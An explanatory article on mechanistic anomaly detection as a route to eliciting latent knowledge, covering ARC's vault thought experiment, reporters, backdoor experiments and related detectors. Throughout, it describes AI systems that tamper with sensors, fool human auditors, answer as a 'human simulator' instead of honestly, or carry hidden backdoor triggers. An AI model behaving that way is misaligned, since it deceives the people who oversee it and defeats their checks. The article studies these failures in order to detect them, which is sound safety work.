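# Mechanistic anomaly detection as an approach to eliciting latent knowledge

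## The vault problem and the idea of checking reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a method, still under development, for detecting when an AI system produces a familiar-looking output in an unfamiliar way. It is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A detector compares the computation behind a new output with the computation behind outputs that people have good reason to trust. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory-focused research organisation, proposed the method as a way to elicit latent knowledge, meaning what a model represents internally about the world but does not state in its outputs.

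A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. The training distribution is the range of inputs used in training and how often each kind appears. An explanation, here, is an account of why a network shows some behaviour on a set of inputs, in terms of its weights and what those inputs are like. People need not be able to understand it. A mechanism is one way the network's computation can produce a given output. The problem arises because two different mechanisms can produce exactly the same output.

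### A diamond, a camera and a predictor

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system works them instead. The system's central component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People judge whether forecast videos look good, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. A search procedure then goes through many action sequences and picks one whose forecast scores well. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the plan itself, and the best plans may be far too complicated for a person to follow.

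The score depends only on the forecast picture, which is also the weakness of this approach. One plan may trap the robber, while another lets the robber take the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows it still on its pedestal. If the two forecasts look alike, the plans get the same score, and the search has no basis for choosing the first. Mark Xu of ARC told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023 that an AI system might find it easier to hack the cameras than to protect the diamond. In that case, a thorough search will tend to turn up the hack, even if nobody designed the system to deceive. This is called sensor tampering, which means making measurements look good without bringing about the good outcome they are meant to indicate.

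Christiano and colleagues think that installing many independent sensors is a sensible precaution, but they decline to rely on it for two reasons. Sufficiently sophisticated plans may defeat all the sensors at once. And even if the sensors keep working, the owner must keep adding more to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI, which Christiano and colleagues regard as a dangerous and unstable position. Someone who works only with today's systems might dismiss the first objection, but the second is harder to dismiss because it applies even while the defence is working.

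In the interview with Filan, Xu said that the diamond always represents a human being who is happy, healthy and alive, and the corresponding tampering would include heartbeat monitors that keep showing a pulse after everyone has died.

### What the predictor "knows"

Suppose the diamond leaves the building during a long, intricate sequence of actions, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show it in place at the end. Once a screen covers the lens, the picture no longer depends on what is in the room, so the predictor's computation has to reflect the screen in some way to get the picture right. Christiano and colleagues work through this for a simplified predictor that uses a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark dependencies and probabilities give their strength. If it forecasts a diamond on camera because a robber will tamper with the camera, the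 tampering must show up in the probabilities it assigns to the variables in between. They concede that a real network will be messier, but doubt that this would make honest answers any easier to get.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not formally define knowledge. It lists signs that together would make a strong case that a model knows a fact. The most useful are that some feature of the model's computation correlates robustly with the fact, and that this correlation causes the model's lower loss (the error score that training reduces). So "the predictor knows about the screen" can be a claim about why the predictor is accurate, without implying that it has anything like awareness.

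Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of finding a training strategy that makes a model report what it knows, whatever internal form that knowledge takes. ARC's fuller statement also requires the model that answers questions to run in about the same time as the original model, do the original task about as well, and take only slightly more resources to train. The question-answering model must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. ARC limits the problem to straightforward questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and sets aside borderline cases and philosophical puzzles.

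### The direct translator and the human simulator

An obvious first attempt is to attach a reporter, an extra component that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. Developers train it on situations where people can be confident of the answer. For instance, they might let a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and easy to see. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when the plans become too clever for people to check.

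Two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator answers from what the predictor represents as true. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at each point in space, the direct translator searches the record for the diamond and converts its position into a phrase a person would use, such as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the forecast video and the action sequence and gives that as its answer, ignoring the predictor's record.

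People are always right about what happened in the training examples, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when tampering is good enough to fool a person. In those cases, which are the ones the owner wanted a reporter for, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If some training labels are wrong, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistakes while the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly.

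Christiano and colleagues try to fix this with better data. A human operator could devise a trick, carry it out and label the result, so that the labels include something an ordinary observer would miss. But a reporter that draws the best possible inferences from human concepts would spot the trick too, and would still fail on an attack that exploits physics no human understands. AI assistants could improve human understanding, but a reporter could then reason from the best theory that people and their assistants can reach on a comparable computing budget, and would still fail on attacks beyond that theory. Penalising complicated reporters could discourage the human simulator, which has to contain an entire model of human reasoning. But that model stays the same size as predictors grow, while translating the predictor's knowledge may get harder, in which case the penalty would favour the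 human simulator once the predictor is large enough.

These counterexamples are all hypothetical and do not show that real networks learn human simulators. ARC rejects a strategy as soon as anyone can describe a coherent case in which it fails, and Christiano and colleagues say only that it is not obvious which reporter would result from training.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalised this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They show that no feedback strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Training may instead produce a system that simulates the evaluation. They model training with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of cause and effect that mark what a system observes, what it decides and what it is rewarded for. In one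 example, a system reports the weather. The system and its developers both see readings for temperature, rainfall and wind, but the developers have no measurement of sunshine, so no reward can depend directly on whether an answer about sunshine is true.

The theorem rules out only certainty that such training will produce an honest system. Training may still produce one, perhaps often, and the theorem does not give a probability. It also applies only to strategies that depend on behaviour alone. It does not cover methods that examine how a model arrives at its output, which is a reason to investigate them.

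### Asking why the diamond appears

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a November 2022 post on joint work with Xu, Christiano examines the prediction itself rather than the reporter. "The diamond appears to remain in the vault" is a very specific pattern. It involves millions of pixels, consistent views from several cameras, and an object whose shape and position hardly change over time. Random pixels would practically never produce this pattern, so there should be an explanation for why a model predicts it repeatedly.

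One explanation is that training fitted the model to a world in which diamonds stay where people put them. Christiano calls this the teleological explanation and wants a different one, which he calls mechanistic. Once training is over, the weights alone determine what the model does with a given input, so it should be possible to explain the pattern from the weights and the inputs without mentioning how the weights came about. The explanation will vary from model to model. A simple predictor might represent objects, including the diamond, as basic units with lasting properties. A more elaborate one might simulate light and atoms, in which case objects persist as a remote consequence of the physics. Christiano does not expect a proof for a model of the second kind, but he hopes for an explanation in some weaker sense.

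The proposal then has two steps:

1. Gather a trusted set, that is, examples on which people are confident that the diamond appears safe because it is safe, and find the explanation for the model's predictions on them. The mechanism or mechanisms at work there are the normal reason.
2. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond on a new input, test whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a different mechanism produced it, the output is a mechanistic anomaly, and the owner should not take the picture as evidence that the diamond is safe.

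Nobody has to say in advance what tampering would look like, or label the hard cases, where human labels would be wrong.

Christiano illustrates the second step with a heist. Normally, consecutive video frames match because the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, which does not change between frames. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the video still shows no change, but the second frame now matches the first because the robber studied the diamond and made an object that reflects light in nearly the same way. One step in the original explanation was that the atoms stayed put, and that step is false on this input. Tampering with the camera breaks the explanation at a different step, because the light reflected from those atoms no longer reaches the sensor.

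Suppose, though, that the fake is a perfect replica, down to the position of each atom, so that the arrangement after the swap is the same as before. Christiano's answer is that the usual reason for its stability no longer holds. Atoms in a solid normally stay in place because they sit in an energy minimum deep enough to withstand small disturbances. The swap was an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement stayed the same because someone engineered the swap to preserve it. This answer works, but it requires a deeper explanation than the first case did. A detector whose explanation stopped at "the arrangement is the same in both frames" would miss the replica, and one whose explanation stopped at "neighbouring frames look alike" would miss even the crude fake.

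Christiano suspects that it may be impossible to steal the diamond while it stays on camera for the normal reason. If an action did leave the normal reason intact, he finds it plausible simply to define that action as not stealing the diamond. This is an intuition about one example, and it assumes a good predictor. The explanation concerns the predictor's computation, so the theft has to change that computation to be detected. A crude predictor that forecasts "whatever is on the pedestal will stay on the pedestal" would predict a safe diamond during the heist by its usual mechanism. Comparing mechanisms would not raise an alarm, and the predictor would have no latent knowledge of the theft to elicit.

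The two steps also leave large questions open, including how to define formally when an explanation "still applies" and how to avoid flagging a new but legitimate way of protecting the diamond.

### Where the idea came from

An appendix to the 2021 report lists an early form of the proposal among the most exciting strategies, under the heading of examining "reasons" for consistency. People expect the world to show certain regularities. For example, a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. A predictor and reporter together should give answers that fit such expectations, and both the direct translator and the human simulator can do this, but for different reasons. The direct translator's answers are consistent because it exposes a structure already in the predictor that links the two moments, while the human simulator searches for a consistent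 story to fit the video. Tracing the reason for the consistency might therefore distinguish the two reporters even where their answers agree.

Christiano and colleagues give an example of what a reason could be. If one neuron stands for "diamond in the room at ten minutes", another for "diamond in the room at eleven minutes", and a large weight connects them, then the connection briefly explains the regularity. One could instead run the whole model on many inputs and observe that the regularity holds, but they count this as the degenerate reason, "just because". They offer little beyond such examples and call the approach "unfortunately pretty vague".

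By the time of the 2022 post, ARC had moved almost all of its effort to this approach. It now sought to explain a regularity in the predictor's own forecasts, which one could then check input by input, rather than the consistency of a reporter with a predictor, as in 2021. Christiano still had no adequate notion of "explanation", and he thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for the relevant behaviour would be impossible, by this plan or any other. He had more confidence in the underlying intuition that honest reporting is closely connected to the reasons for regularities in the training data, and he expected ARC to stay interested in it even if mechanistic anomaly detection proved unworkable.

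## How the task differs from ordinary anomaly detection

Xu introduced the method to Filan by first describing an older problem, in which a factory wants to hold back its bad widgets. Nobody can say exactly what a bad widget is, but the average widget is good. So the factory measures several properties of every widget and withholds any that is more than a few standard deviations from the average on two or more of them (a standard deviation measures how far items typically lie from the average).

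This test needs no description of a defect, but it does need a measurement on which bad widgets stand out. In the vault, the camera picture cannot be that measurement, because it looks normal after successful tampering. Measuring the inputs is also difficult. According to *MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes by awestover, many of the inputs a system meets in use will differ somewhat from its training inputs, and a detector that treats a large share of them as suspicious is not acceptable. Xu proposes applying the factory's idea to the reasoning that produces an output instead.

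### Christiano's formulation

In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano states the task with a function f that takes an input and returns a real number. The function combines an AI model with some property of its output, such as how safe the diamond looks in the predicted video. On a data set D, the value f(x) varies naturally around its mean, E[f]. Given a new input x\*, the question is how much of the deviation

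f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

A made-up case shows what this asks. Suppose f is the sum of two parts, g and h. The part g depends on ordinary matters such as the strength of the locks, while h responds only to a screen in front of the camera. No input in D includes a screen, so h is zero throughout D and all the variation there comes from g. For a new input,

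f(x\*) − E[f] = (g(x\*) − E[g]) + h(x\*).

The bracket is the part due to normal reasons, and h(x\*) is the part due to a new one. If the mean is 10 and the new input scores 14, the extra 4 could come from better locks, from the screen, or from both, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. If weak locks took 4 off and the screen added 4 back, the score would equal the mean, and the factory's test, applied to f, would pass the input as average.

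A real network does not come divided into g and h. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Erik Jenner and collaborators write that researchers have no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, pose a yes-or-no version of the task. A defender has a model's trained weights and a trusted set, but knows nothing about the training process or data, and must classify each new output as normal or anomalous. This version applies directly to outputs that are not numbers, such as the label "airplane". But it does not naturally accommodate a mixed case, in which half the deviation comes from the locks and half from the screen.

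### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

Christiano distinguishes between how unusual an input is and how f handles it. A model may behave anomalously on an innocuous input or normally on an outlier. The table lists the four combinations and shows whether a detector that looks only for unusual inputs would flag each one.

| Input | Mechanism | Example | Input-only detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Normal | A model adds two numbers of a size common in its training | Rightly silent |
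| Unusual | Normal | The model adds numbers larger than any in its training, using the same algorithm | False alarm |
| Ordinary-looking | Different | An image classifier answers "airplane" because of an imperceptible trigger in a harmless photograph | Miss |
| Unusual | Different | A string of nonsense characters makes a language model answer "170" to any sum | Right, but for a poor reason |

Xu gives the example of a model that adds large numbers. If the model has learned a general procedure for addition, it can apply that procedure to numbers it has never seen, and Xu would not want a detector to flag the result. This depends on the network, because one that had only memorised a table of small sums would have to process large numbers differently, and the same input would then belong in the bottom row.

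The hidden trigger activates a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the trigger is in the input. Keenan and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that can reach the answer "airplane" either from the features of an airplane or from a small checkerboard pattern. People can see a checkerboard, but other attacks change the pixels too subtly for them to notice. Such an image must still differ from a clean one in some way, but to build a detector that reliably catches it, the designer would have to know which property to measure, as in the factory example. Other triggers look ordinary. awestover imagines a model containing a rule that causes a disaster if the year is 2027, and a date in a prompt is unremarkable.

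The nonsense string comes from a reader's comment under Jenner's post. One prompt asks a language model for 78 + 92. Another asks for the same sum but includes a string that an attacker has optimised to make the model answer "170" whatever the numbers are. Both answers are correct, but only the answer to the plain prompt depends on the sum. A reply to the comment cautions that when the forced answer is also the right one, it may be hard to know how far the anomalous mechanism is at work. An input-only detector would flag the string, but it would equally flag other nonsense that had no effect on the addition.

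A better measure of strangeness would not fully fix such a detector, because the same input should be flagged in some cases and not in others. Xu and Filan discuss an AI journalist that has to report an attempted coup in Russia which its leader abandons within a day, an event unlike anything in its training. Xu hopes that a detector would not raise a flag if the system keeps describing what its cameras show, as it always has, but he wants one if the system starts making the story up. The news is the same in both cases, so a test based only on the news must get one of them wrong.

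"Unusual" can also mean two different things. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, from anomaly or outlier detection, which looks for points that differ greatly from the others. An outlier may be a rare member of the same distribution. Mechanistic anomalies can also occur without any change of distribution. Xu gives the example of an AI system that meets only the kinds of situation it met in training, each as often as before, and does something terrible in one case in a billion. Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would not flag that case.

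### What the builder of a detector has to work with

Jenner breaks a detection task into a function f, usually a neural network; a distribution of trusted inputs, on which f is assumed to behave normally; and a distribution of untrusted inputs, some normal and some anomalous. Whether an untrusted input is anomalous depends on f as well as on the input. The detector's builder has f and a sample of trusted inputs, and may also have untrusted inputs, but does not know which of those are anomalous.

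If the builder did know, the task would be ordinary supervised learning. The builder could record the network's activations on both kinds of input and train a classifier, often called a probe, to tell them apart. This can work well on the kinds of anomaly that are labeled. But awestover points out that if the anomalous mechanism never occurs in the probe's training data, there is no reason to expect the probe to respond correctly when it first appears. The vault's owner has this problem because they have no reliable labels for the most skillful tampering.

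*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes an experiment with all of these parts. Johnston and colleagues trained language models to answer correctly when a name such as Alice appeared in the prompt, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when a name such as Bob appeared. The trusted set held only Alice-like prompts, from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set mixed Alice-like and Bob-like prompts from the hardest quarter. The researchers knew which test prompts were which, but used that knowledge only to score the detectors. In what they call the online setting, a detector learns only from trusted data, as it would have to if it were to catch the first anomaly that arose. In the offline setting, it may also learn from the unlabelled test prompts.

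The normal test prompts are harder than the trusted ones, so a detector that reacts to any departure from the trusted set will flag good answers as well as bad ones. One dataset, made up of science questions, had an extreme and unintended shift. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues kept the dataset to test how well detectors handled this shift.

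Earlier versions of these datasets used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could score well by noticing that "Alice" was missing, which is a fact about the prompt and not about how the model arrives at its answer. Johnston and colleagues replaced each name with a set of 16 and put different names in the trusted and test sets. They compared the two versions using one detector, which did no better on the new version of any dataset except modular addition, and did much worse on many. Some of the earlier success had probably come from recognising names. A test for mechanistic anomalies can therefore reward ordinary anomaly detection unless its designers prevent it.

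### Where the line blurs

A common baseline runs out-of-distribution detection on a network's activations instead of its inputs. The builder records the activations on the trusted set, computes their average and how they vary, and flags a new input if its activations are too far from that average. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the trusted activations vary little. This is close to the widget factory's rule, but uses activations instead of measurements.

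Such a detector looks inside the model, but it is arguably an unprincipled test of mechanism because it treats the activations as a list of numbers and ignores what the network does with them. An adder given very large numbers might well produce activations outside the trusted range while following its usual algorithm. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes a related problem with finer-grained tools: current methods for breaking activations into separate features identify which features are active, but not which mechanisms are, because the network's weights implement the mechanisms.

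Li and colleagues make the opposite criticism of these detectors. They argue that a detector built on a classifier's features can show whether an input produces unusual features, but not whether it comes from a new distribution. In one demonstration, they trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis detector separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily.

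This result is clearly a failure for out-of-distribution detection, but it might be correct for mechanistic anomaly detection. If the network labels a dog as a cat through the same computation it uses for cats, the mechanism is normal even though the answer is wrong. The experiment cannot establish that the computation was the same, because similar features late in a network may come from different computations in earlier layers.

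Li and colleagues also found that the detector improved by more than 10 percentage points on average across four larger image classifiers when they kept only the directions in feature space that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images. Choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, which someone looking for an unknown form of tampering doesn't have. Directions that helped detect one kind of unfamiliar image could also make detection of other kinds worse.

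EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of its new mechanistic methods consistently outperformed "non-mechanistic" baselines, which look only at activations. The two tasks are also hard to separate for methods that don't use activations. Keenan and colleagues compare inputs by how the model's behaviour on them depends on its weights, and they have preliminary evidence that their detector flags out-of-distribution images as well as backdoors. That could be a correct result, if the network processes unfamiliar images by a different mechanism, or the detector could be responding to any unfamiliar input. These explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody has an independent record of which mechanism the network used on an unfamiliar image, whereas experimenters know which inputs contain a backdoor trigger.

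### The same term in causal statistics

Some statisticians use "mechanistic anomaly" for a fault in the process that generated the data, with no AI model involved. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, consider an odd pressure reading in an industrial plant, which may mean that the sensor is faulty or that the physical process has changed. They give each variable a true value, which depends on its causes and random noise, and a recorded value, which normally equals the true one. A measurement anomaly replaces only the recorded value with an outlier, while a mechanistic anomaly replaces the true value, so its effects can spread to whatever that variable influences. If pressure drives the flow through a pipe, a real change in pressure should alter the flow, but a faulty gauge should not. When a variable influences nothing else,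 the two anomalies are indistinguishable in their model, provided that both produce the same range of odd values.

The vault example gets a different label in each vocabulary. Suhr and colleagues would class a screen in front of the camera as a measurement anomaly, because it changes the recorded picture without itself moving the diamond. For Christiano, a forecast that shows the diamond because of that screen is a standard example of a mechanistic anomaly, because the mechanism he means is the predictor's computation.

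## What is gained by not translating the model's concepts

When ARC announced its 2021 report, it said the core difficulty was learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A direct translator needs this mapping, but the predictor's computation may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to "diamond" or "in the vault". Mechanistic anomaly detection is appealing in large part because it might work without the mapping.

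### A dictionary nobody has

Christiano and colleagues compare the translator to a dictionary. To tell whether there is a diamond in the room, the translator might check whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor's model are equal. Such an entry is specific to one predictor, and many changes to its internals would turn the answers into gibberish. People would need to know what the variables stand for to write such entries by hand. Training might not find them either, since a human simulator does equally well on every example that people can label correctly.

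An ontology is the set of basic things a person or model uses to represent the world, and Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology mismatch" for cases where two ontologies don't line up. In their standard example, people think about solid objects while a predictor might track atoms or fields. Each extra layer between the two ontologies can make translation more complicated. Counting the people in a room, for instance, is simpler from a list of solid bodies than from the values of a field. A model's concepts can also be more abstract than people's, as when it forecasts society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or wants.

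Christiano and colleagues don't think the deep physical mismatch is very likely. They worry most about messy computation that matches no abstraction a person would recognise. Their evidence was that language models in 2021 contained some structures that researchers could identify and many that they could not. This evidence is only suggestive, and they concede that such models might mostly use human concepts that researchers had not yet found.

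Even if people learned the predictor's concepts, they might still need a way to translate them. Christiano and colleagues consider a procedure that searches for the change to a person's model of the world that would most improve its predictions. The best model might predict very well but contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. They compare this to aliens giving us the code of the simulation we live in. People could run it, watch themselves walk around in the resulting video, and perhaps work out after a few years of study how the code corresponds to everyday things. Christiano and colleagues want a way to recognise the right correspondence for any model, and they do not have one.

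The mismatch also causes trouble for the definition of honesty. Friedl and colleagues count an answer y to a question about a variable Y as honest if y is the most probable value of Y according to the system's own model:

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every possible value y′,

where o is what the system observes. If the system's model has no variable Y, these probabilities do not exist, and no answer is either honest or dishonest by this definition. Friedl and colleagues avoid the case by assuming that the system and its developers share the same variables. They leave open what an honest answer would be otherwise.

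### Comparing causes instead of concepts

Suppose an AI represents the world as constantly changing fields, and its owner wants to know whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. To translate that question into the AI's concepts, someone has to decide which patterns in the fields count as "the same chair". Christiano and colleagues instead ask why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. If an intruder has swapped it for a lookalike, it looks the same for a different reason than if nobody had touched it, as with the fake diamond in the heist. If the intruder had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, people could argue about whether to call it the same chair, but the reason it looks the same would still clearly differ from that for an untouched chair.

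The human concept need not be accurate. In another example, people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the AI represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, their illness may have its usual cause, whatever people call it, or a bioterrorist may have found the guest list and poisoned everyone on it. Christiano and colleagues regard their example as a fuzzy case and would not reject a method for failing on it.

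Jenner applies the idea to a small imaginary network that predicts what the vault's camera will show. The network first computes one of three internal states: the diamond is safe, the diamond is gone and a screen hides the theft, or the diamond is gone and there is no screen. It then turns that state into a picture, which is the same for the first two states.

The network can be written with three units, a, b and c. Exactly one of them is on for any input, and the forecast shows a diamond if a or b is on. A researcher studies the network only on trusted inputs, where a is always on and b and c never seem to matter. This gives the researcher a partial explanation, that a produces the diamond picture.

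| State | Unit that is on | Diamond in forecast? | Does the partial explanation account for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | a | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen, with a screen | b | Yes | No, so the detector flags it |
| Stolen, without a screen | c | No | There is no diamond picture to explain |

The test still works if the researcher erases the first column. The researcher still has three unnamed units, a record that unit a produced the picture throughout the trusted set, and a new input on which something else produced it. Jenner argues that the detector needs only the relevant part of the network, not a description of what that part represents. A researcher who wanted to recognise tampering by understanding the network would have to work out what unit b does, which could be very hard without knowing how the camera can be tampered with.

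The example makes detection easier by giving each state its own unit. In a real network, the two routes to a diamond picture might share most of their units and differ only in how those units interact. The partial explanation also has to leave b out. "Either a or b produces the picture" correctly describes the whole network, but it covers every diamond forecast, so a detector using it would never flag one.

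### Could an alien concept fit both cases?

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Ramana Kumar argues that the normal mechanism might keep operating after the diamond is gone. The predictor may have circuits that behave like a belief in lasting objects on the trusted set but aren't really about lasting objects. On a new input, these circuits could still predict a steady diamond in the usual way, even though the human explanation, that the diamond is there and the cameras work, is no longer true. Vikrant Varma adds that a robber could exploit the difference between the predictor's notion of permanence and the human one. This would be a serious drawback of not translating the model's concepts, because the computation would be normal and nobody would have checked whether normal computation was still safe.

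Christiano replies that he still cannot construct such a case, even if he assumes the predictor is as strange as possible, provided that it predicts stable diamonds. He asks what is happening in the world to keep the diamond on camera, and what circuit would naturally cover both that event and an undisturbed diamond. If the predictor is mistaken and the diamond will not appear, he is less concerned, since developers can train on the new data.

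If the forecast is right, his proposal needs only one sub-explanation, rather than every explanation, to account for the trusted examples but not for the new forecast. A sub-explanation is an explanation with some of its mechanisms left out. He tentatively thinks Kumar's scenario cannot happen. But neither of them had a formal definition of "explanation", so the lack of a concrete counterexample is weak evidence.

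Kumar also suspects that the proposal cannot be falsified. A counterexample would be a predictor that knows the diamond is gone even though the usual explanation of its forecast still applies, and he thinks this knowledge would rule out the usual explanation. Christiano answers that researchers can look for cases where a model intuitively seems to know the difference between two mechanisms but no explanation separates them. They can also avoid the word "know" and look for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors even though, under every available explanation, it does so for the normal reason. This makes the claim testable in principle, provided the eventual definition of "explanation" does not depend on what the model knows.

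### Where human concepts come back in

A detector still depends on human concepts, since someone first has to decide which sensors and patterns matter, but people apply those concepts to things they can observe. In his interview with Filan, Xu imagines a neural network that classifies whether the camera image shows a diamond. Training that network requires a human idea of what diamonds look like, but no knowledge of how the predictor represents them.

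According to the Alignment Research Center post, this method of identifying the diamond cannot use a single sensor to distinguish the diamond's presence from other events on the causal path to the sensor, such as nobody attempting a theft. Christiano proposes adding a different kind of sensor, such as a pressure plate, and looking for the common cause of both readings.

The choice of pattern also determines which hidden differences matter. Christiano and colleagues imagine a man named Bob with tiny machines in his brain. Alice asks him for a random number and he says "7", partly because of the machines. They do not require a warning here, because people expect no explanation for the number beyond chance. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and a machine that has replaced the relevant part of Bob's brain works out "Paris". It would be plainly wrong to say that Bob gave this answer because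 he learned it in school. A detector that compared everything in Bob's head with an ordinary brain would flag both answers, but one that looked only for the normal explanation of his correct answers would have no reason to flag the random number.

People also have to certify the trusted set in human terms and decide what a flag means. In the small network, they can infer from a flag that something other than *a* produced the picture, but not that it was a screen. In a more complicated network, a new and legitimate defence might trigger the same flag. Jenner suggests that people might have to treat the flagged activity as bad if even a detailed investigation cannot establish what happened. Christiano and colleagues would allow an AI to describe an incomprehensible form of tampering as chance, as long as its answer did not endorse the ordinary story.

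### Asking for a strawberry

People could use the same kind of pointing to make requests. In Xu's example, a person who sometimes had a strawberry in front of them during training now asks the AI to put one there "for the normal reason that strawberries appear". The person could ask for iron in the same way. Neither request requires defining strawberries or iron in the model's terms, because the sensors and past examples specify what the person wants. The AI should reject plans that merely make the sensors register a strawberry.

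Christiano and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which an AI creates a strawberry from scratch. Because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, they trace the object's history instead. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. A strawberry that the AI assembled from atoms has a different history, so the two can be distinguished without deciding whether the assembled one is "really" a strawberry.

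It is harder to ask the AI for something new. Xu thinks a very clever person might be able to ask for a better camera, but he is unsure how. Presumably the trouble is that the trusted examples show only what the existing cameras do and don't include a better one. If people build a sixth camera themselves, he expects the AI to keep choosing actions based on the original five until people supply trusted examples that cover all six. They could use the first five to check those examples. As a baseline, he imagines an AI that protects people from dangers such as meteors and other AIs while people improve the sensors.

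New methods can still produce familiar outcomes. Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center post, pointed out that a new cancer drug cannot work "for the normal reason" if there has never been a cure. Christiano replied that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, but need not stay healthy for the normal reason. Vaniver had already suggested this reading, but doubted that it would extend to designs for a Dyson sphere, a huge structure for collecting a star's energy, where the outcome is unfamiliar too.

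Requests of this kind can therefore replace some verbal answers. Instead of asking the model whether the diamond is really there, we can test whether it appears on camera for the normal reason. But if it appears for a different reason, the test doesn't show where the diamond is now.

### When the normal reason is a simulated human

A reader of Jenner's post wondered what happens if the model has learned to simulate a human or a camera instead of predicting whether the diamond exists, so that a search for the circuit behind its answers finds the simulator. A human simulator predicts what a viewer would conclude, and it does this the same way whether or not a screen hides a theft. Its mechanism would therefore be normal even when its answer was wrong. With human-readable labels, a researcher might notice that the circuit models a viewer, but the reader doubted that a detector could catch the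 problem without them.

Whether the difference can be detected depends partly on how far back the explanation goes. The step from picture to viewer's verdict is the same in both cases, but the small network produces the picture through a in one case and b in the other. An explanation that starts from the finished picture won't include this difference, but one that covers the predictor might. Jenner gives a similar example of an AI-run company in which part of the system predicts a human auditor's verdict. In honest cases, it predicts approval because the company has done nothing too bad. If the AI has tampered with documents, the predicted approval also depends on the auditor failing to spot the tampering, a factor that didn't matter in the trusted cases.

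Jenner agreed with the reader that he had glossed over an important difficulty. His reply separates two situations:

- **People can check for tampering if they make enough effort.** They may be able to build a trusted set that covers so many cases that they can afford to flag everything outside it. The detector would mainly guard against rare failures with high stakes.
- **People cannot check the hard cases, even with help from AI.** The detector then has to generalise correctly from easy trusted examples to harder ones, and Jenner thinks this requires an extra ingredient.

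Interpretability, the study of networks' inner workings in terms people can understand, could supply that ingredient. Jenner also mentions Christiano's idea of pointing to a hidden cause through several sensors, and a practical method from Redwood Research based on a similar intuition. This alternative relies on assumptions about the kinds of solution training tends to find. He considers it more promising than hoping ordinary training will yield a direct translator, but he is far from confident that it will work. He argues for pursuing it alongside interpretability because their chances of success are not perfectly correlated.

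The reply concedes a lot, because doing without labels is easiest to defend where people could have checked for tampering anyway, and people can't check for the thefts that motivated ELK.

### From a tampering detector to ELK

Jenner was not sure how ARC hoped to get from detecting tampering to solving ELK more broadly. How large that gap is depends partly on which questions need answers. Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in the causal history behind "humans look safe". Humans might look safe because the data doesn't come from the camera, because the camera faces a moving picture, because the people on camera are automata or actors trained to look happy, or because tiny computers control some of their neurons. A perfect tampering detector would flag each of these as a departure from the normal reason without identifying which one it was. Christiano said in 2022 that ARC's newer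 approach was quite similar to this part of the 2021 report.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow questions of this kind are enough for deploying powerful AI safely, because people who remain safe can work out harder questions later. But their sketch of how this might work requires more than detecting anomalies. In it, a person compares possible versions of themselves tomorrow, one who ate and one who missed a meal, and chooses which should make later decisions. A detector could help confirm that the people in a forecast are as they appear, but it would not answer questions about events that leave no trace on any sensor. A full solution to ELK would have to answer those questions if they were straightforward and the model knew the answer.

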